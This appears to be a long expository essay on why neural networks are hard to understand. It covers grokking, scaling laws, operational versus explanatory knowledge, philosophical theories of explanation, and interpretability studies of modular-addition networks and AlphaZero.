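Stein and Raidl list several training phenomena that researchers did not expect from the usual view of optimization. One is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. In one case, the network got nearly every training example right within a thousand steps but did badly on unseen ones. It got nearly all of those right as well after close to a million steps, long after anyone watching the training score would have stopped.

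For small networks on tasks like this, researchers can now explain much of what happens. When they decoded one that had learned a form of addition, they found that a general method had been taking shape well before the test score improved. Training also penalized large weights, and the general method needed smaller weights than a memorized list of answers, so the penalty gradually favoured it. This explanation depends on knowing what the general method looks like. Developers of a language model can't use it to predict which abilities will appear late in training.

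The other is benign overfitting. A model overfits when it fits the accidents of its training data, such as wrong labels, along with the pattern. Large networks that fit noisy data perfectly often do well on new cases, contrary to textbook warnings.

For example, suppose a formula adds up weighted inputs, and one of its training labels is too high by 1. The formula also has k irrelevant inputs, each randomly +1 or −1. The smallest weights on these inputs that absorb the error have a size of 1/k each. On a new case, their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 1/√k. The size of this error is 1 with one irrelevant input and about 0.01 with 10,000.

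In 2020 Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, overfitting is harmless in linear regression, which uses formulas of this kind. Deep networks are harder to analyse because training also changes what the hidden units respond to. As Beisbart noted, their success on new data remains hard to explain.

### Can anyone remove this opacity?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. Their argument has three premises:

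1. Training is sensitive to the starting weights and the data, and it involves feedback between the weights and the slope of the loss.
2. Each of these properties makes the learning process harder to understand.
3. The properties are fundamental to learning, so damping or eliminating them would fundamentally change how such systems learn.

If so, nobody can remove these sources of opacity and keep the same kind of learning. Stein and Raidl add that research into reducing opacity "might be a pipe dream", except where people build interpretable systems from the outset. That exception may be large. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, very simple models do about as well as complicated ones on most noisy problems whose data fit in a table. But nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a language model.

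The premises are weaker than they look. Feedback doesn't always make a system hard to understand. The weights u and v influence each other at every step, but a little algebra shows that they end at 1 and −2 from any starting point if the steps are small enough. Feedback becomes an obstacle when combined with other things, such as the hidden layers of a large network. As for the third premise, developers could make the order of the data irrelevant by calculating each slope over all the examples at once, as the calculation for u and v did, although this would take a great deal of computation for a large model. Kwok and colleagues also made training less sensitive to its starting weights by using a wider, shallower network and increasing the step size more slowly at the beginning. The networks still learned, though some sensitivity remained.

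The argument is also about learning opacity. People can investigate what a network's weights do now without knowing how training produced them, so even a permanent gap in our knowledge of training wouldn't show that trained models must remain unexplained.

A more basic objection is that people can sometimes understand a system even though it remains sensitive to small changes. Small disturbances in the atmosphere grow, so nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year. But anyone who knows about the tilt of the Earth can explain why July in Paris will be warmer than January. Stein and Raidl are sympathetic to this approach and suggest that finding the right level of coarse-graining, or how much detail to leave out, might be promising.

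Language models show regularities of this kind. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and finds generally very consistent training dynamics, with some outliers. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs. A difference of that size changes the typical probability of the right next token by less than 1%. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) reports that most results about which grammatical patterns its models learned barely changed across three seeds.

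*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares individual predictions from models trained with different seeds. At first, the models all spread their probabilities almost evenly over the vocabulary. Their predictions then became more alike as they learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, the predictions diverged sharply as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest never really did. All of them kept improving, even while they diverged. Researchers can partly explain the order of these phases, since word frequencies are useful before a model can use context. It is harder to explain the probability that one model gives a rare word in a particular sentence.

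But even coarse facts about an outcome can depend on small differences. Stein and Raidl give the example of a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof, where a tiny push decides which side it rolls down. How strongly a model associates professions with gender is also a coarse fact, and in experiments by D'Amour and colleagues it varied widely with the random seed. For such traits, the best available explanation may be statistical: a certain share of training runs with this data and design produce them. Finding that share requires training the model many times. That is affordable for a model with 410 million parameters, but Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times larger, and its developers are unlikely to train it 50 times to find out which of its traits arose by chance.

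## Knowing how to operate a system

Developers can train a new model without being able to explain how training produced the last one, and people get useful work out of chatbots every day without ever examining a model's weights. Both groups have *operational knowledge*, which means they know how to get a system to do something and how reliably it does it under known conditions. *Explanatory knowledge* is knowing why a system behaves as it does, well enough to say what would change if its parts or inputs were different.

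Operational knowledge combines the ability to use a system with information about its reliability, and a person can have one without the other. A user may get excellent answers from a chatbot without knowing how often it is wrong. Someone who has measured its error rate on a thousand questions may still be bad at writing prompts (the instructions and other text that a user gives a model).

### Is know-how a kind of factual knowledge?

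Philosophers have long debated whether an ability consists of knowing facts, and Ryle (1945) argued in *Knowing How and Knowing That* that it doesn't. He imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them all but may still play badly because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Another maxim about when to apply the others wouldn't help, since he would have to apply that one intelligently too, and so on without end.

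Ryle also rejects the suggestion that know-how consists of generalizations of the form "whenever so and so, then such and such". He argues that a person could accept any number of these and still not know how to cook or drive, and that someone with a knack for cooking might never have considered one.

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended the view that Ryle attacked. They argued that knowing how to swim means knowing, of some method, that it is a way for you to swim. One objection is that a person could learn this fact by watching a swimmer while an instructor says "you could swim like that", and still be unable to swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore require the person to know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of the method in the way that guides action.

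Critics find this condition obscure or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that it doesn't solve the problem. Carlotta Pavese defends it by comparing a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out. Defenders also reply to Ryle's regress that people often use what they know without considering it first, as when they turn a doorknob on the way out of a room.

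Knowing how to operate a system differs from being able to explain it on both Stanley and Williamson's account of know-how and Ryle's. On Stanley and Williamson's account, an engineer who knows how to train a language model knows that a certain procedure is a way to train one, but that fact doesn't include why the procedure works. On Ryle's, the engineer has a skill that no list of facts could replace, and that skill doesn't include the reason either.

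Ryle thought one could always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed by stating the rules that the performance follows. In chess, those rules would explain most of a player's success. But when someone is good at prompting, part of the explanation lies in the model, which even a complete account of the user's habits would leave out. The debate matters more for teaching, because if Ryle is right, a newcomer can't acquire an expert's skill just by memorizing a guide to prompting.

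### What users know

In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" raised a language model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7%. The word "First," did almost as well, at 77.3%, but "Let's think" only reached 57.5%. Part of the explanation was that the phrase made the model write out intermediate steps, which then became part of the text it used to predict the answer. This didn't explain why the other two openings beat "Let's think" by about twenty points, but users could benefit from the phrase without knowing why it worked.

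Such knowledge lets a user predict that a prompt will probably work again on similar problems with the same model. It is less useful when something changes, even something that looks irrelevant. Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that changing only a prompt's formatting, such as spacing and separators, could shift the accuracy of one Llama 2 model by up to 76 percentage points. Prompting knowledge also goes out of date. Developers have since trained models to work through problems at length without being told to, so Kojima's phrase now adds little.

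Users can also overestimate what they know. In a 2023 study by J.D. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, ten people with little experience of prompting tried to improve a cooking chatbot. They tended to draw conclusions from a single success or failure, and they expected the chatbot to respond to instructions as a person would. One success is very weak evidence that a prompt is reliable, because a prompt that works only half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first try. Five successes in a row would be better evidence, since the same prompt would produce them only about 3% of the time.

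*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues that people can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good judgment and a minimal but sufficient knowledge of what the systems do. In one example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator couldn't have predicted the error, but looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no further action. This works because the operator can check the output without knowing how the system produced it. Wood and Rebera acknowledge that the same error could kill someone if the system controlled a weapon and could fire without human approval. Judgment also helps less when checking an answer is as hard as producing it.

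### Pilots and autopilot modes

Users can understand a system poorly even when engineers have written every rule in it. In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots used cockpit automation. The pilots generally managed well on routine flights, but in unusual situations, especially under time pressure, many did not know what the automation was doing or what it would do next.

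Much of the trouble came from modes, which are settings that change how the autopilot responds to the same input. An autopilot may change modes without a direct command. For example, it may switch from climbing at a chosen rate to holding altitude as the aircraft approaches its target altitude. A pilot who misses the change will expect the wrong behaviour.

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought it likely that the crew had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that controlled vertical speed. In that mode, the display showed "33" for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would have been about 880 feet per minute, so if the investigators were right, the aircraft descended nearly four times as fast as the crew intended.

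The crew's operational knowledge would have been adequate in the mode they apparently thought they were in. The rule they needed already existed, and any engineer with the documentation could have told them what "33" meant in each mode. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical speed with four digits. A better display or manual can correct this kind of confusion because somebody already knows the rule. When a language model responds differently to two prompts that mean the same thing, its developers often have no such rule to look up.

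### What engineers know

Engineers know training recipes, such as which variant of gradient descent to use, how large its steps should be and how much data to supply. They learn much of this by trial and error, and trials that stop early can mislead. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) compared two variants, Adam and AdamW. The model trained with AdamW overtook the other only about 80% of the way through training but finished clearly ahead, so anyone comparing them at the halfway point would have chosen the wrong one.

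A more expensive mistake was making models too large for the amount of data they were trained on. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times as much computing power make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers concentrated on size. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 for the same tenfold increase in computing power.

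They traced part of the disagreement to the schedule by which engineers usually shrink the steps of gradient descent during training. A model does best if the steps reach their smallest size just as training ends, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, whatever the amount of data. Measurements taken early in a long schedule therefore understated how well a model could do with less data. The old recipe had produced the best language models of its time, so engineers had little reason to suspect it.

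### The most exact recipe

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. They are probably the most exact operational knowledge that engineers have about language models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

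L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an ideal model, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine a writer's next word. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling a model's size removes about a fifth of the extra loss from its limited size.

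Hoffmann and colleagues tested their approach by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of Gopher but used about as much computation. The first two columns of figures in the table come from applying the 2022 formula to both models. The last two use different constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated these in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), after reconstructing 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart. Each figure is rounded separately.

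| Part of the loss | Gopher, 2022 constants | Chinchilla, 2022 constants | Gopher, 2024 constants | Chinchilla, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| From limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| From limited training | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total | 1.993 | 1.937 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

The 2022 formula puts Chinchilla ahead by 0.056, so it should typically give the right next token a probability about 6% higher. Chinchilla did turn out better, by about 8% on one standard collection of Wikipedia articles, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set may have contained some of the test text.

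Besiroglu and colleagues found two problems with the 2022 constants. Hoffmann's team had averaged the formula's errors over all the models instead of adding them, so the program searching for the best constants stopped too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 then made the published formula fit even worse. That formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20, in line with the team's other two methods. The corrected formula also gives about 20.

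The two sets of constants give almost the same predicted loss for Gopher but divide it differently among the terms. Limited training accounts for 0.25 of the loss under the old constants but only 0.13 under the new ones. Most of that difference is now included in E, the part of the loss that no model could remove. An accurate prediction of the total loss is therefore weak evidence for the interpretation of each term.

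Later work keeps the general approach but narrows what people can infer from it. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant because α and β are nearly equal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model for longer because it will be cheaper to run.

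The formula is also better at describing results than at forecasting them. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula fits the original data well overall, but predicts less accurately as the gap in computing power grows between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a revision that usually extrapolates better. In two comparisons on one collection of training runs, the revision reduced the error of the farthest predictions by about 6% and 84%.

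### A lower average error does not say which abilities appear

Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher. But it did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios, and on 4 of the 62 tasks that Hoffmann and colleagues used from another collection, BIG-bench. The formula could not have identified these tasks, because its only inputs are the size of the model and the amount of data.

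The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one ability can barely affect it. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 10% to 90%. The loss on those tokens falls by about 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.0022. That is less than the typical difference of 0.008 between training runs of the 300-million-parameter model mentioned in the previous section. A developer who watched only the loss could therefore fail to notice when a model learned to add.

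Researchers have therefore tried to find scaling laws for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable law in most cases, even when the training and validation data stayed the same. Some scores rose suddenly, some rose and then fell, and others had no clear trend. The paper leaves open whether better measurement could overcome this.

Part of the irregularity comes from how people score tasks. If a problem takes ten steps and earns credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves about 0.1% of such problems. At 70% per step it solves about 3%, and at 90% about 35%. The final score appears to jump although the underlying skill improved steadily. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that task performance is still difficult to predict even with carefully chosen measures.

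*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. More encouragingly, it also reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. This may let developers study a small model in place of a larger one with the same loss. But it doesn't let them predict what a model will be able to do at a loss that nobody has reached yet, or explain why a particular loss should bring a particular ability.

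### What evaluators know

Somebody has to test a new model to find out what it can do. An evaluator can know how often a model succeeds on a described set of tasks without being able to train it. If the model completes 90 of 100 tasks drawn at random from a large set, its success rate on the whole set is probably between 83% and 94%. The evaluator can use that range to predict how often the model will succeed on further tasks from the same set, but not which ones it will fail.

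The result also depends on how the evaluator uses the model. Chinchilla answered 16.6% of one set of factual questions correctly when the prompt contained no worked examples, and 35.5% when it contained 64. Either figure alone would have described the model's ability poorly, so a useful evaluation has to report the prompts as well as the score.

Evaluators know least about how a system will perform where real use differs from the test. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, cites image classifiers that were much better at recognizing cows on grass than on a beach. A test set made up mostly of cows on grass would have hidden the problem. Scores can also mislead when the training data include test questions, or when developers improve the score without improving the ability it is supposed to measure. Even the ranking of methods can depend on which tasks the test's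 designers chose.

### Is this alchemy?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told the main annual conference on neural networks that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting an award for a paper he had written with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. Rahimi granted that alchemy had worked in some ways, since alchemists contributed to metallurgy, glassmaking and medicine, but they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He thought alchemy was acceptable for photo-sharing services but not for systems used in health care or public debate. One of his examples came from an engineer whose training runs went from an error rate of under 25% to nearly 100% after another team changed how some software rounded numbers.

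Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding was valuable, but argued that inventions have usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had once neglected neural networks for more than a decade, partly for lack of theory, despite evidence that they worked.

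Batch normalization, one of the techniques Rahimi criticized, gives some support to both him and LeCun. It rescales the activations inside a network during training, and its inventors said it helped by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added random noise that made those distributions unstable again, and the networks still trained well. Engineers had been right to use the technique, as LeCun would have expected, but many had been repeating a doubtful explanation of why it worked.

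Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, revisited the charge that machine learning is alchemy in 2026. Doctors also use treatments that they don't fully understand, and nobody calls medicine alchemy, so incomplete theory can't be the whole reason for the label. Nguyen gives two other reasons. The first is that when a neural network does something unexpected, it is often unclear whether to look for the explanation in its neurons, the interaction of its layers, the training procedure or the data. In a mature science, people usually know the right level to look at, such as the cell or the molecule. The second is that networks learn features that people can't readily interpret.

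Nguyen calls thorough testing, monitoring and reliable deployment *operational rigor*, and argues that in AI it substitutes for understanding. Aeronautical engineers test designs whose behaviour they already understand in theory. AI developers use test scores to find out how well a system works and then improve it, so they can make progress without a theory. Nguyen counts scaling laws as one of the field's few successes in prediction, but adds that the effectiveness of scaling has reduced the need for explanations.

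LeCun's comparison with the steam engine has a problem, because engine builders had more reason to want a theory than AI developers do. Sadi Carnot's work on heat, which helped to found thermodynamics, began with a question of practical importance to engine builders, which was how much work an engine could get out of its fuel. AI developers can lower a model's loss by making it larger and training it on more data, without knowing why that works.

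## Knowing why a system behaves as it does

Philosophers of science disagree about what counts as explaining something, such as why a larger language model has a lower loss. Three accounts have been especially influential, and explaining a neural network requires something quite different under each.

### Laws, interventions and mechanisms

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explaining an event means deducing it from a general law and particular facts. For example, we explain why a rod grew longer by citing the law that metals expand when heated and the facts that the rod is metal and somebody heated it.

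By this standard, a network's output is surprisingly easy to explain, because anyone with the weights, the input and the formula can deduce it by calculation. Hempel might have objected that a network's formula isn't a law of nature. A deduction from the physics of the chip would meet that objection, but we would learn even less from it. Scaling laws also come close to meeting the standard, since an engineer can use them to derive a model's loss from its size and its training data.

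A well-known counterexample shows that deducing a fact isn't enough to explain it. Given the angle of the sun, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the length of the shadow. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

In his 2003 account of explanation, James Woodward handles this case by asking what would happen if someone intervened. Sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp does nothing to the pole. For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would differ if the things it cites were different. The first section's account of the small network does this, because we can use it to predict what the network would compute with a different output weight. To meet Woodward's standard in a large network, people must find something they can change, which may be a pattern across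 many weights, and correctly predict the effect. Making a change and watching what happens is much easier, since anyone with the weights can do it.

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver proposed in 2000 that explanations describe mechanisms, which are parts and activities organized so that they regularly produce the behaviour being explained. In the small network, h1 counts the active inputs, h2 responds only when both are on, and the output subtracts twice h2 from h1. In a large network, someone first has to discover what the parts are, and they may not be single neurons.

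### Marr's levels and Hills's abilities

An explanation also has to be at a useful level. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels, using a cash register as an example. At the computational level, the register adds prices, and addition is the right operation because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters them. At the algorithmic level, it represents numbers in some notation and follows certain steps, such as carrying a digit. At the implementation level, gears or circuits carry out those steps.

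Engineers know a network's implementation in full, and they know part of the computational level because they chose the training task. They mostly lack functional transparency, which is Creel's term for knowledge of the algorithm. With a language model, even their knowledge of the computational level is incomplete, because "predict the next token" describes the training task but not what the model computes when it translates a contract.

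People can also know a correct explanation without understanding it. The philosopher Alison Hills argued in 2016 that understanding why something is so means being able to follow someone else's explanation and give one in your own words. It also means being able to infer the result from the reason and the reason from the result, both in the original case and in similar ones.

For example, someone who understands the network, unlike someone who has only memorized the sentence "h2 detects the case where both inputs are on", can work out what happens if we change the bias of h2 from −1 to −1.5. When both inputs are on, h2 now reaches only 0.5, so the network wrongly outputs 1. They can also work out that changing the output weight from −2 to −4 would repair it. On Hills's account, a company doesn't understand its model just because a published paper correctly explains it; somebody at the company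 has to be able to use the explanation.

### A network that adds on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) contains what is probably the best-known explanation of a trained network. The network does modular addition: it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

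The network was a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden ReLU units, a very small version of the kind of network behind most language models. It showed grokking, taking about 10,000 passes through the training data to do well on the pairs it hadn't memorized.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and two standard identities then give the position of the sum:

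cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The remainder takes care of itself, because 113 steps around the circle lead back to the start. Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c with a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This score is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c, so the network picks the candidate with the highest score.

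With a single circle, the right answer barely outscores some wrong ones. When k = 1, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2 degrees apart, so for 100 + 30 the wrong answers 16 and 18 each score 0.998. A different frequency puts other numbers close together. When k = 14, neighbours are far apart, but numbers 8 steps apart are almost in the same place, because 14 × 8 is 112. The network instead used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 steps away, would score about 2.6.

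### Testing the explanation

The cosine formula with these five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. A formula can fit well without describing what the network does, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network.

Researchers removed frequencies from a network's output one at a time. Removing any of five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did no harm. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also replaced the activations of 433 hidden units with values calculated from simple trigonometric formulas, and the network stayed just as accurate.

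The most telling test involved ten patterns of activation in the hidden layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only these patterns halved the loss, while removing only them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. These results largely meet Woodward's standard, because the explanation predicted which changes would do damage.

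The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues see the circular method forming before the test score improved. Between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, the losses barely moved, but deleting the five frequencies increasingly hurt the network's performance on its training examples. Even so, the researchers had no general way to predict when the test score would jump.

### What later researchers corrected

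Nanda and colleagues (2023) wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm a network learned for modular addition. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that this account described the hidden layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer turned one into the other. The algorithm relies on trigonometric identities that require multiplying cosines and sines, and ReLU units don't multiply their inputs together.

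Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some similar networks used another method. They called the method that uses the identities the Clock and the other one the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle, and the line from the centre through the resulting point indicates the sum. The method works badly when the numbers lie on nearly opposite sides, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The complete networks of both kinds got every answer right, so their accuracy could not show which method they used.

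Yip and colleagues then explained the hidden layer of the Pizza networks. The layer approximates an integral whose value is the cosine score, in the way that adding up thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each hidden unit contributes something like one rectangle. With this explanation, they could use the weights to calculate a limit on the layer's error without running it on every pair.

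It now seems doubtful that there were ever two methods. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined all the hidden units of one frequency together. The inputs to these units formed the same disc in the Clock network as in the Pizza network. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. They used a modulus of 59, so this isn't a direct test of the network from 2023, but it casts doubt on the multiplication step in the original explanation.

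The mistake was easy to make. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the Clock formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores generated with the Pizza formula, and vice versa. A good fit to the outputs is therefore not enough to tell which method produced them.

Later revisions have kept the circles, the use of several frequencies and the final cosine score. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the proposed methods have in common as an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only the right answer scores well at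 every frequency. Researchers therefore had the outline of the algorithm right in 2023 and have since revised one of its steps.

The way researchers describe a network can also make it look harder to understand than it is. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly every frequency, and researchers suspected a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the apparent complexity came from analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is the remainder of some power of 3, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6, so the product of 2 and 6 leaves the same remainder as 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the multiplication network uses only a few frequencies and is adding on a circle too.

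### Four things to explain

Someone who asks for an explanation of a network may want to understand a single output, the network's general behaviour, its training, or the part of the world that it makes predictions about. Explaining one of these can leave the others unexplained.

We can explain why the network answered 17 to 100 + 30 by following two angles around five circles. To explain why it gets all the other pairs right, we need an account of the general method, including why the five frequencies together leave no wrong answer with a high score. Both questions concern prediction opacity.

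Why training produced this method is a question about learning opacity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training doesn't have to find waves just because they can represent modular addition. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain part of the process. At the start of training, each hidden unit contains a random mixture of frequencies. The frequency that is strongest and best aligned with the unit's output weights grows fastest and crowds out the rest, so the random starting weights determine which frequencies the network ends up with. The proofs mostly concern a simplified network whose units square their inputs. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also objects that analyses of this kind take the frequencies for granted instead of deriving them from the data.

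The network in this case was predicting the results of addition, which people already understood. Scientists who use networks to study disease or the climate don't understand their subjects as fully.

### Understanding the world through an opaque model

Sullivan (2019) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is *link uncertainty*, not opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent.

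Sullivan compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One tells melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. The other was said to detect sexual orientation from pictures of faces, and its developers used it to support a theory about the origins of sexual orientation. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance can be a sign of cancer, whereas the supposed connection between facial shape and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial. Sullivan concludes that the mole network gives us more understanding, and that the difference can't be due to opacity.

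*How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* (Sullivan, 2022) describes another case, in which medical researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could let low-risk patients recover at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. But a more interpretable model trained on the same data had learned to rate patients with asthma as very low risk, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so they decided not to use the network.

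This case partly supports Sullivan. The crucial fact was about hospitals, and the researchers could not have found it by inspecting the network's weights. But they knew which fact to look for only because they could read the other model's rules.

The same difficulty affects the mole network. Medical evidence links cancer to certain features of a mole, such as an irregular border, but this is a reason to trust the network only if the network responds to those features. Suppose doctors had usually placed a ruler next to the moles that worried them. A network that had learned to recognize rulers might do well in tests, but the medical evidence would give no reason to trust it. Even a network that responds to the right features may just be reproducing what dermatologists already know. If it has found a new sign of cancer, people can't tell from its verdicts alone what that sign is.

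Sullivan has since conceded part of this in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, accepting that there is also an internal problem, because people need to verify that the dependencies they extract from a model match how it works. They need more transparency when mistakes would do more harm. The remaining disagreement is about how much people have to know about a model's internals. Knowing which features it relies on seems necessary, but knowing the role of each weight usually doesn't.

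### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside a model for concepts that humans lacked. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* shows that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations, although it never saw a human game.

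AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for combinations of activations that were consistently higher along the preferred one. They treated each combination as a possible concept, and kept those that helped another AI system learn to play similar positions and that carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. They then collected chess puzzles that illustrated each remaining concept.

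In one position, AlphaZero pulls its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. Most players would continue attacking the black king.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve a set of chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried a new set. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often on the new set. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42%, and 38% to 44%. These percentages are consistent with sets of 12 to 16 puzzles, so the smallest gain may have been one puzzle. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary. With so few people and puzzles, it's hard to say how much the grandmasters gained from the concepts and how much from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

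The grandmasters seem to have gained some of the abilities on Hills's list, since they applied what they had learned to new positions. They would find it harder to give the reason in their own words, because Schut and colleagues found it difficult to name the concepts without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters also learned about chess, not about how AlphaZero computes its moves. Such lessons may be limited if strong networks move away from human ways of describing a position. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%.

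### The gap between operating and explaining

A computer can run the adding network on all 12,769 input pairs in moments. Someone who has done this knows every answer the network will ever give, but still doesn't know what those answers depend on. A system can therefore be opaque even when there is no uncertainty about what it will do.

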